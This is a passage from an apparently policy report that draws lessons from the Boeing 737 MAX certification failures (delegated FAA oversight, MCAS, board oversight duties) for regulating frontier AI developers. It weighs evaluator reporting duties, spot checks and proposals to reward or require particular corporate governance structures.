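The MAX updated a 1960s design. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that compensated by automatically pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In both crashes, this sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

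In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32 percent) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent), according to figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general that the House committee cites. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the aircraft's tail more forcefully at low speed. Within hours of approving the change, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

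Some of Boeing's delegated staff knew more than the FAA did. The committee documented four cases:

| Period | What delegated staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system | One agreed to the plan |
| 2015 to 2018 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken over 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic" | At least four knew, and none told the FAA |
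| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and false sensor readings could affect it | One raised the concerns inside Boeing, where colleagues discounted them |
| 2017 | A warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | One agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 |

The simulator result was the most important of these, because FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. If the FAA had known about the result, its engineers would have had a strong reason to question the whole design.

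The committee acknowledges that not all of this conduct broke FAA rules. Delegated staff had to judge whether the aircraft complied, but no rule specifically required them to report a worrying test result. An honest employee could therefore do the delegated job correctly and still leave the FAA unaware of the danger.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records, and a panel of international regulators also found that the FAA had delegated too much. The inspector general published a further review in February 2021, and the committee's Democratic leaders said it confirmed their findings (House Transportation Committee (2021)).

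### How commercial pressure reached the delegated staff

Boeing was trying to catch up with the Airbus A320neo when it developed the 737 MAX. Its main promise to airlines was that pilots who flew the previous 737 could fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200, so an FAA decision to require it could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

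A conflict of interest explains Boeing's 2013 plan for describing MCAS. According to the minutes of a meeting that year, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The employee who agreed to the plan had been delegated to represent the FAA, which needed to know about new features, but worked for Boeing, which would gain if the FAA gave this one little attention.

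Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. The programme cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. In 2013 an engineer proposed an extra speed indicator that Boeing had fitted to the 787, but managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have required simulator training. After the first flight, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

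Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in November 2016, at the height of the certification work. Among respondents, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two leaders of the MAX programme said they had known of the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

The survey does not show that 39 percent of the staff made false findings, since people can feel pressure and resist it. The second figure is in some ways more troubling, because if nearly a third of the staff were afraid to report pressure, a regulator could not take a lack of complaints as a sign that they were independent.

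The FAA had already tried to correct this problem. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 enforcement cases, after investigators found that some delegated staff had represented the company instead of the FAA. The settlement barred the delegated unit's two most senior managers from advocating for Boeing. The survey came ten months later, so that rule had evidently not been enough to make the staff below them feel free of company pressure.

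### Pressure inside the regulator

The FAA's own engineers could not always correct a bad finding either. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee described the FAA as outmatched in meetings with Boeing.

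Only a quarter of the safety staff invited to take the survey did so, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the cases in which managers overruled engineers show that expertise is of little use to a regulator whose managers do not back it, and doubling the number of engineers would not have changed those decisions.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed most of these weaknesses. For makers of large passenger aircraft, the Act has several provisions about delegated staff:

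- The FAA must approve each person the company selects, and assign its own advisers to the delegated staff.
- Delegated staff may talk directly to the FAA, and the company may not forbid it.
- Supervisors may not interfere with their work, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. The FAA can fine supervisors who do.

The Act also extended federal whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees generally, whereas the AI laws in California and Illinois protect mainly safety staff. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can control the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical new feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

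These last two rules would probably have helped most in the MAX's case. The protections help an employee who wants to speak up, but several of Boeing's delegated staff may not have realised that the simulator result mattered outside the company. A duty to disclose the system and its assumptions doesn't depend on one employee recognising a problem and being willing to report it.

The protections also left Boeing in control of its staff's careers. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs. An employee may find a small pay rise harder to challenge than a threat, because the manager can give many other reasons for it.

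Closer review takes time. On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses. It required new flight-control software, clearer warnings and a redesigned anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine. Part of the delay was therefore spent making the aircraft safer. An AI developer would find such a wait much harder to accept, since competitors could release several generations of models in the meantime.

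### Withdrawing delegation in steps

The FAA can also take back delegated work. In 2019, after the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight, leaving a hole in the cabin. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month. The limit had little effect at first, because Boeing built fewer than that for more than a year anyway, partly because of a strike and its own efforts to improve quality. The FAA then raised the limit in steps, to 47 by summer 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

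Like the growth limit on Wells Fargo, this cap gave investors a reason to want better controls. It also rewarded partial progress, which the bank's all-or-nothing limit did not. If each aircraft brought in $50 million (an illustrative figure), raising the limit by nine aircraft a month would allow up to $5.4 billion more revenue a year.

The FAA restored delegation gradually too. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months both found similar levels of production quality, so from 20 July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates for the MAX and the 787 again. Government inspectors now spend more time looking for faults earlier in production.

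Taking turns was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare two sets of inspectors on the same product. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and its inspectors may become less careful now that the trial is over, so the FAA will need to keep checking a sample. The trial also covered only finished aircraft that should match an approved design. It did not test whether Boeing's staff would report a flaw in the design itself, such as the one in MCAS.

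The FAA may also struggle to keep checking Boeing effectively. An inspector general's audit found weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve production problems at the company, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

### The directors' duty of oversight

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and its shareholders used Delaware law to hold its directors responsible. Under a doctrine named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

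Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, because they must show bad faith and even a system that works badly usually protects directors from liability. For many years courts dismissed nearly all such claims at an early stage.

A 2019 case made the first kind of claim easier to bring. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote in the court's opinion that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. Blue Bell's managers had dealt with health inspectors, but its board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. The court held that following health regulations at the factory was not board oversight, and let the case proceed.

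Regulation helped define what the board had to watch. Later in 2019 another Delaware court, in a case about the drug developer Clovis Oncology, said that boards must be more rigorous when outside rules govern a company's central operations. Directors can see from such rules which dangers matter legally, and they can't easily claim that they had no way to learn of the warnings that inspections produce.

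In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted managers' assurances that the MAX was safe. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and ruled that the shareholders could pursue both kinds of *Caremark* claim. Boeing could not defend its board by pointing to the FAA's approval of the aircraft.

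Under delegation, Boeing's staff told the FAA that the aircraft complied, the FAA certified it, and the directors could then treat the certificate as proof of safety. Both the FAA and the directors were therefore relying largely on Boeing's employees. The ruling required the board to have its own source of information rather than rely on the certificate alone.

The directors settled two months later, without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing itself, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Although the lawsuit was a private one under corporate law, the settlement also added a protection for Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA, by requiring the company to appoint an ombudsperson to whom they could take concerns.

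### Why the lawsuit came after the crashes

Shareholders could hardly have brought this case in 2016. They could not see the board's minutes or Boeing's survey, and they would have needed some credible evidence of wrongdoing to demand internal records. A lawsuit on the company's behalf also seeks compensation for its losses, but Boeing was profitable and its neglect of safety had not yet caused any large losses.

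The threat of such a lawsuit can still influence a board earlier. A director who has read the Boeing ruling has a personal reason to ask for a safety committee and regular reports. But the risk to directors is modest, since insurers paid the whole settlement. A board can also protect itself by holding meetings, even if nobody asks difficult questions at them. The families of the people who died had no claim under this duty and had to rely on other laws.

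Knowingly breaking the law is bad faith, which gives directors of AI companies a reason to obey a safety statute, but they might try to avoid learning of violations by never asking. The *Caremark* duty addresses this, because failing to set up any way of finding out can also be bad faith. California's SB 53 and similar laws strengthen the case that catastrophic risk is mission critical for a frontier developer, although no Delaware court appears to have decided the question. The argument would be easiest to make against OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is AI models. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their directors could argue that AI safety was one risk among many.

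### When regulators rely on a developer's own evaluators

AI regulators already depend on companies' employees much as the FAA does. The European Union's AI Office reads reports based largely on tests that developers run or commission, and California receives developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally. But the employees who run these tests have no official duty to the regulator, and the regulator has no say in choosing them.

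The regulator could respond by repeating a sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results and the regulator repeats 10 of the tests, chosen at random. If the developer has misreported 20 results, the regulator has about a 66 percent chance of picking at least one. If it has misreported only one, the chance is 5 percent. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing widespread dishonesty but would probably miss a single alarming result, like the one from Boeing's simulator.

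A regulator can learn of a single result only if the person who saw it comes forward. A law could require developers to name the evaluators whose findings the regulator relies on, and to let those evaluators contact the regulator without a manager's permission. The regulator could approve their appointment and dismissal, and review their pay if they complained of retaliation. Boeing's staff could meet their formal duties without mentioning the simulator test, so the law should also require evaluators to report any result that contradicts an important safety assumption, even if the model passes every required test. This duty might have required OpenAI's staff to report the suspicious activity they noticed weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

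Evaluators under such duties could flood a regulator with trivial reports to protect themselves. The regulator would need people who could tell which reports mattered and run their own tests when they disagreed with the developer. Hiring them would be difficult, because the developers want the same experts and can pay them in shares. A regulator could borrow specialists from universities or national laboratories, but it would still need permanent staff who knew each company well enough to notice what was missing from a report.

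Those experts would also need authority inside the regulator. The law could require any senior official who overruled them in a developer's favour to send written reasons to an inspector general. Officials could still make bad decisions, but it would be harder for them to side with a developer quietly.

A regulator could then adjust how much it delegated, as the FAA did with airworthiness certificates. It might at first repeat all of a developer's cyberattack tests, then repeat fewer once its results consistently matched the developer's. But where experts disagree about what a test result means, as with the size of a safety margin, matching results would not justify leaving the decision to the developer's staff.

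## Proposals to regulate AI developers according to their corporate structure

American bank supervisors restrict banks whose management they grade poorly, and the FAA checks Boeing's aircraft less often once the company's own inspectors prove reliable. Several legal scholars propose treating AI developers similarly. Some want the law to require every company to have a particular internal body, and others want regulators to favour companies that already have one. Either way, a regulator would have to judge whether the structure actually restrains the company or exists mainly on paper.

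### How government could encourage better structures

In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) doubt that either regulation or corporate governance alone can control the risks of AI. They suggest that corporate governance should supplement regulation, while government makes good governance easier to sustain.

The mildest option is lighter regulation for companies with a preferred structure. If the law required every developer to test its models, such a company could have more freedom in designing the tests, or regulators could examine its tests less often. Government agencies could also favour these companies when awarding contracts. An organisation outside government could hold patents, copyrights and trade secrets and share them only with companies that had proper governance and committed to safeguards.

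This shared property would probably appeal more to developers that are trying to catch up than to the leaders, which already own the most valuable secrets. It also should not include safety tools, such as a good method for stopping a model from helping with weapons, because the companies with the worst governance would need them most.

At the other extreme, the government could allow only companies with a preferred structure to develop AI. A federal regulator could grant each developer a charter, set conditions on its governance, and revoke the charter if the company behaved unsafely enough. This would remove less careful competitors within the country, though not those abroad. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would still have the government regulate the remaining companies.

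McDonnell and Rozenshtein also consider letting the government appoint one or a few directors, or send observers to board meetings. They compare this to a proposal to give bank regulators a "golden share", a share with special powers, in the most important banks. At OpenAI in 2023, a government director could have heard the board's doubts about Altman directly. But directors usually have to keep a company's secrets, so a statute would need to let a government director pass warnings to the regulator. The director might also share the priorities of the administration that made the appointment. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors, and such a government might choose a director who pushed for faster development.

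One of their reasons for helping mission-bound companies has weakened since 2024. They feared that these companies would struggle to raise enough money, and doubted that even the $6.5 billion OpenAI was then seeking would cover its future computing costs. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 suggests that mission-bound companies can raise enough. A better reason to help them now is that they lose customers when they hold back a model.

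### A compulsory safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue against leaving the choice of corporate structure to companies. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not prevented the conflicts found on ordinary boards. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. Fan and Nguyen take these and other departures over safety as a sign that OpenAI's structure was ineffective.

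Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the field. With help from specialists inside and outside the company, the committee would monitor the risks of AI, recommend a compliance programme to the full board, require regular audits, and set up oversight of managers. Such a committee could have asked OpenAI's engineers whether a model had skipped its safety review, instead of relying on Altman. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money they would rather spend on building models, but do not think the burden is too great.

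Their precedent is the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The federal regulation they cite mainly requires a company to disclose whether it has these committees and which members are not independent. The duty to have them comes largely from stock exchange rules, which a company can avoid only by giving up its listing. A state rule would be easier to avoid, because a company's board is governed by the law of the state in which it incorporates. If only Delaware passed the amendment, a developer could reincorporate in Nevada. The rule would also not cover Google and Meta, because they are not start-ups.

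The committee would have little power of its own, since Fan and Nguyen do not give it a veto over releases or protect its members from removal. Investors often control a start-up's board and could replace a member who caused delays. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, might publish a list of willing experts. Experts who wanted a seat would then have a reason to seem agreeable to investors.

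Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more demanding structure, an "Artificial Intelligence Corporation" under Delaware law. It would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, much as German companies have a supervisory board to oversee managers. AI systems would also have to pass gates during development. If the oversight board controlled those gates, it would have set points at which to stop a project, unlike Fan and Nguyen's committee.

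### Requiring, rewarding and penalising

The law can make a company's treatment depend on its structure in three ways:

| Link | Examples | What a regulator must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Require a structure | A compulsory safety committee, or a charter with conditions | Whether the company has the structure and uses it |
| Reward a structure | Lighter review, tax relief, government contracts, protection from lawsuits | Whether the structure makes this company safer than others |
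| Penalise its failure | Limits on releases or growth until the company repairs its governance | Whether this company's governance has failed |

These proposals differ from the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. Their regulation would apply to companies above a spending threshold, regardless of corporate structure. Regulation based on structure would place different burdens on two companies of the same size if their structures differed.

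Rewarding a company for its structure requires the regulator to know the most, because the regulator gives something up in the belief that the structure makes the company safer. Ball's plan, for example, would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, so injured people would bear the losses if that belief were wrong. Other rewards are less risky. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that American tax rules discourage foundations from owning businesses, an arrangement common in Denmark. A private foundation generally cannot hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Congress could relax this limit for foundations that control AI developers, which would not weaken any safety test.

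Regulators need to know less to penalize a company for failed governance than to exempt it from tests because of its structure. The Federal Reserve needed to know only that Wells Fargo's board had failed to limit the bank's growth, not which type of board is best for banks in general. Requiring a particular structure, such as a committee, falls between these two approaches. A useless committee wastes money, but it does not directly expose the public to more danger because the company is not excused from any test.

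### Which feature should count

Legal form is the easiest feature to check and tells a regulator the least. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a benefit corporation can use the public interest as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that little in the law would stop it. Other features give particular people more power, but a company could defeat each of them if it stood alone:

| Feature | What it adds | How a company could defeat it |
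|---|---|---|
| Public benefit form | Directors may put safety ahead of profit | Choose directors who prefer profit |
| Protection from removal | Safety directors can resist investors and founders | Choose compliant people at the start |
| Veto over releases | Safety directors can stop a model | Keep bad test results from them |
| Separate budget and staff | Safety directors can find problems themselves | Ignore what they find |

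A regulator that rewarded only one feature would also favour some companies over others. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's Foundation has a veto over safety decisions and Anthropic's Trust does not, so rewarding vetoes would favour OpenAI. Rewarding companies for keeping overseers off their own boards would favour Anthropic, even though its stockholders can remove the trustees.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites evidence that when a foundation owns a business, keeping the foundation's directors apart from the business's managers helps to preserve the mission. Other studies suggest that these businesses do best when the foundation's directors see themselves almost as owners. According to *Amoral Drift*, Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, are unlikely to develop that attachment.

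Fan has since warned that the new structures, which protect developers from investors, also remove traditional checks and concentrate decisions in a small group of insiders, according to Loyola Law School's *Governing the Wild West of AI*. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, sees corporate governance as the missing piece of AI safety and would give workers a voice in it. Workers often learn of dangers before directors do, but OpenAI's staff used their leverage against a cautious board in 2023. Representatives elected by staff who own shares might also favour speed.

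A regulator could examine how companies make decisions instead of choosing between legal forms. It could select a recent release and find out who had the power to stop it, who could have dismissed that person, what that person knew about the test results, and whether they had any staff outside the product team. A company with an ordinary board could do better on this test than a public benefit corporation.

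The structure also has to respond to the right events. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's arrangements create real friction, but that this friction "fires on the wrong triggers". For example, a veto over finished models would not have stopped the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Little proof that structure makes companies safer

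McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge that "the jury remains out" on OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures. They find some encouragement in studies of foundation-owned businesses, which usually perform about as well financially as similar companies and often take somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on social benefits, but it is also fairly positive.

These findings may not apply to AI. Fried and Reiter studied Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company controlled by a foundation, and concluded that the foundation's mission closely matches investors' interests. The company's directors therefore seldom have to choose between the two. An AI developer's safety directors are most useful when safety and profit conflict, such as when a profitable model may be dangerous. There are also only a few frontier AI developers to study, whereas Bennear could compare thousands of factories.

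For nearly a decade, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary programme, the National Environmental Performance Track, to reward well-run factories. Members committed to do more for the environment than the law required, and received public recognition and modest relief from regulation. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) found that the evidence did not support officials' claim that the programme attracted hundreds of the country's top environmental performers. Members stood out most for how readily they engaged with government and community groups. The EPA closed the programme early in the Obama administration.

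A similar scheme for AI could attract the developers with the best policy staff instead of the safest ones. Those staff would be good at writing applications and explaining their company's committees to officials, and the regulator would see far more of this work than of the company's decisions about dangerous models.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a closer equivalent between 2017 and 2022, according to its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*. It explored overseeing medical software from companies with "a robust culture of quality and organizational excellence" by first appraising the company and then giving its products a shorter review.

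Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* reports that the FDA initially thought, after looking back at the companies in the pilot, that an appraisal might be enough to let some software onto the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* explains that by the end of the pilot, the agency wanted further development before it would rely on the appraisal alone, even for low-risk devices, partly because the devices and their uses varied so much.

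The pilot was too limited to prove that the approach cannot work. Few companies took part, and the FDA could formally try the new process only on certain novel devices, as MedTech Dive reported. But the agency had long experience with medical products and was considering only low-risk ones. An AI regulator would have less experience and would judge models that could do much more damage.

### When a sham pays

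A reward also gives companies a reason to imitate the structure without accepting its restraints. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the law professors Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur call hybrids like OpenAI "governance theatre". In their view, the nonprofit gives the company a good reputation and the business raises the money, but neither effectively restrains the other. A company that wanted only the reward would want such an arrangement, though the description may be too harsh on OpenAI, whose safety committee had delayed two models, according to its chair's later testimony.

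As an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator offers faster approval to any developer with an independent safety board, and releasing a model earlier is worth $100 million to the developer. A real board costs $60 million in staff, computing power and delayed projects. A sham board with friendly directors and no staff costs $5 million, but the developer loses another $300 million if the regulator exposes it.

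If *q* is the chance of exposure, the sham's expected profit in millions of dollars is 100 − 5 − 300*q*.

| Choice | Profit if *q* is 20% | Profit if *q* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No safety board | $0 | $0 |
| Real safety board | $40 million | $40 million |
| Sham safety board | $35 million | −$25 million |

The sham is profitable at a 20 percent chance of exposure but not at 40 percent. It breaks even when 300*q* equals 95, or at a chance of about 32 percent.

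A company that cared only about these sums would still choose the real board if the chance of exposure were 20 percent, because it would earn $5 million more than with the sham. It would prefer the sham only if that chance were below about 18 percent, where 95 − 300*q* equals 40. The 32 percent threshold matters for a company that would never accept a real board, for instance because its founder refuses to let anyone else veto a release. That company chooses between a sham and nothing, and it is probably the one a regulator should worry about most.

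The calculation assumes the company keeps the $100 million even if the regulator later exposes the sham. If the company also had to give up that money, exposure would cost it $400 million and the threshold would fall to about 24 percent. A regulator that catches few shams could therefore compensate by taking back the reward.

The penalty also has to grow with the reward. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1.3 billion a week, so an earlier release could be worth far more than $100 million to a leading developer. If it was worth $1 billion, the company would gain $995 million from the sham before any penalty, so losing $300 million would not deter it even if exposure was certain.

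Even a 32 percent chance of exposure may be hard to achieve. A sham board can hold as many meetings as a real one and produce the same minutes. Friendly directors may also sincerely agree with managers that every model is safe, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the directors had not used their own judgment. The best evidence would come from staff who had warned the board and seen it do nothing.

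### The danger of lighter review

Even honest companies can make the public less safe if regulators relax too much. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the greatest risk of unusual governance may be that it gives regulators "a false sense of security".

Suppose developers submit ten dangerous models, and ordinary review catches 80 percent of them. Lighter review catches only 60 percent.

| Review | Effect of governance | Dangerous models submitted | Dangerous models released |
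|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 10 | 2 |
| Lighter | None | 10 | 4 |
| Lighter | Stops half before review | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Stops half before review | 5 | 1 |

Ordinary review misses 20 percent of dangerous models and lighter review misses 40 percent, so governance must at least halve the number that reach review for the public to be no worse off. If it exactly halves that number, only the companies benefit, through faster approval. If the regulator had kept the ordinary review, only one dangerous model would have reached the public.

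Sham boards make the condition stricter. If two of the ten dangerous models come from companies with sham boards, those boards stop neither of them. The real boards must then stop five of the other eight, or about 63 percent, to bring the total down to five.

It also matters which dangers governance finds. Suppose eight of the ten dangerous models have obvious faults and two have subtle ones. Ordinary review catches all the obvious faults, lighter review catches three-quarters of them, and neither catches the subtle ones. If governance stops five models with obvious faults, it halves the number of dangerous models, leaving three with obvious faults and two with subtle ones. Lighter review then misses an average of 0.75 models with obvious faults and both with subtle ones, so an average of 2.75 dangerous models reach the public, compared with two under ordinary review.

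If governance stopped only the two models with subtle faults, and lighter review missed two of the eight with obvious ones, the public would be no worse off, even though governance had stopped only a fifth of the dangerous models. A safety board that hears from engineers about dangers the regulator's tests do not cover is therefore a better reason to relax those tests than a board that repeats them. But whether a board hears about such dangers is also the hardest thing for a regulator to verify.

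### Changes of control, fairness and capture

A company can change after it qualifies for a reward. Gadinis (2026) notes that xAI was a public benefit corporation for only about a year before it became an ordinary company. If a regulator had approved a model during that year, the company selling it might no longer have the same corporate structure. A company can also change without amending its charter. After November 2023, OpenAI had the same legal structure but different directors, who had seen what happened to the people who challenged Altman.

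Conventional companies could reasonably complain that rewards are unfair. Citeline reports that at least one critic of the FDA's pilot asked whether it gave certain companies an advantage. If Google tested its models more thoroughly than Anthropic, it would seem perverse to review Google more strictly because it lacks a trust like Anthropic's. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would accept some unequal treatment, since they want to offset the advantages of companies that pursue profit more freely. But if the reward depended on what safety directors could do rather than on who owned the company, Google could qualify by giving a committee real power.

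Developers would also lobby for a definition of good structure that fits their existing arrangements. Officials with broad power to decide which companies are well governed can use it to reward allies and punish critics. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

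A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation to write rules for all frontier developers under a government agency's supervision. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The proposal relies on the organisation's own governance and on the agency to prevent capture. Developers would at least have to argue over the rules in one place, where each could object to a definition that favoured another. This would do less to prevent rules that suited all of them, such as a low standard for safety committees.

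### Safer ways to use structure

The least risky reward saves a company time or paperwork but keeps every safety test. A developer with a trusted safety board could file one routine report a year instead of four, or have its models reviewed first when the regulator has a queue. In the example above, review would still catch 80 percent of dangerous models. One dangerous model would reach the public instead of two if the board was real, while a sham board would leave the number at two, the same as without the reward. The main disadvantage is that other developers would wait longer for review unless the regulator hired more staff.

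If a regulator wanted to relax its tests for a company, it could start with a trial period. The FDA's *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* reports that the agency applied both the new and the traditional process to each submission during the pilot. An AI regulator could likewise run both a full and a lighter review of each model and compare the results. The company would gain nothing during this period, but the public would not bear the risk of the experiment.

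Probation for AI developers would have to be long, because each developer releases few major models. If one in ten of a developer's models was dangerous, the developer would still have a 35 percent chance of submitting ten safe ones in a row. The regulator could learn more from each model by planting known faults in a test version and checking whether the developer's safety staff and the lighter review found them.

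A reward should also end automatically if control of the company changes. The rule could apply if investors removed the guardians, the company merged or changed its charter, or most of the safety directors left within a year. The last condition would have covered OpenAI in 2023. The rule would also protect the guardians, because dismissing them would end faster approval for the company's models. The company should then return to ordinary review but keep the right to sell its products, because officials are more likely to enforce a consequence that does not threaten the company's survival.

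Finally, a regulator could match penalties to the seriousness of a governance failure. If a safety committee missed a meeting, the regulator might inspect more often. If managers hid a test result from the committee, the regulator might repeat all the company's tests at the company's expense. If they hid results again, the regulator could block new releases until the company had replaced those managers and shown that results reached the committee. These penalties could apply equally to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

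Penalties of this kind have two weaknesses. The regulator has to discover the failure first, and SVB's examiners hesitated to act even after discovering failures. Companies might also keep fewer records so that nobody could prove what the committee had known. The law could reduce the second problem by requiring companies to keep these records and penalising faults they report much less than faults they conceal.

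### The case for regulating conduct alone

A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating developers without regard to their corporate structure. A model that helps someone make a virus is equally dangerous whether a charity or a conventional company releases it. If the same tests applied to both, a regulator would not have to decide whose directors were sincere, and no company would gain a regulatory advantage by adopting a structure only for show. A developer could still set up an independent safety board if it thought one would help its models pass, but the public would have little reason to require a board at a developer whose models could pass without one.

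ARI would hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI elsewhere lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as leading developers. If it means these three, this happened at a company with a trust (Anthropic), a conventional company (Google) and a company controlled by a foundation (OpenAI), so corporate structure did not reliably predict which commitments would last.

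Ofir and Levine-Schnur give legislators two options. The first is to make nonprofit control binding, through independent boards and enforceable missions. The second is to accept that profit-seeking companies will dominate AI and regulate them as such, through competition law, transparency rules and safety requirements. Neither option involves regulating a hybrid more leniently because it has a mission.

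The main weakness of regulating conduct alone is that someone must be able to measure that conduct. In 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules, and eight days later Anthropic proposed government testing modelled on the FAA's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal explained how federal law would override state law in much more detail than it explained how to measure a model's risks or who would measure them. The Institute concluded that most of what the system needed did not exist yet. Until it does, a developer could pass every official test and still release a dangerous model.

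Rules on conduct can also cover what happens inside a company, which tests before release do not. A regulator can require every developer to tell its directors about an alarming test result within two days, forbid managers to punish the person who reported it, and make the directors record why they continued. Such rules do not favour any legal form, although they would be easier to follow in a company whose directors had time and staff for safety.

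Even under these rules, the public would still depend on directors to stop a model when they suspect a danger that no test can yet confirm, especially when the regulator's tests can detect little. But a regulator with weak tests would also struggle to tell which companies have directors who would make that decision well, so it would have little basis for exempting any company from the tests it does have.
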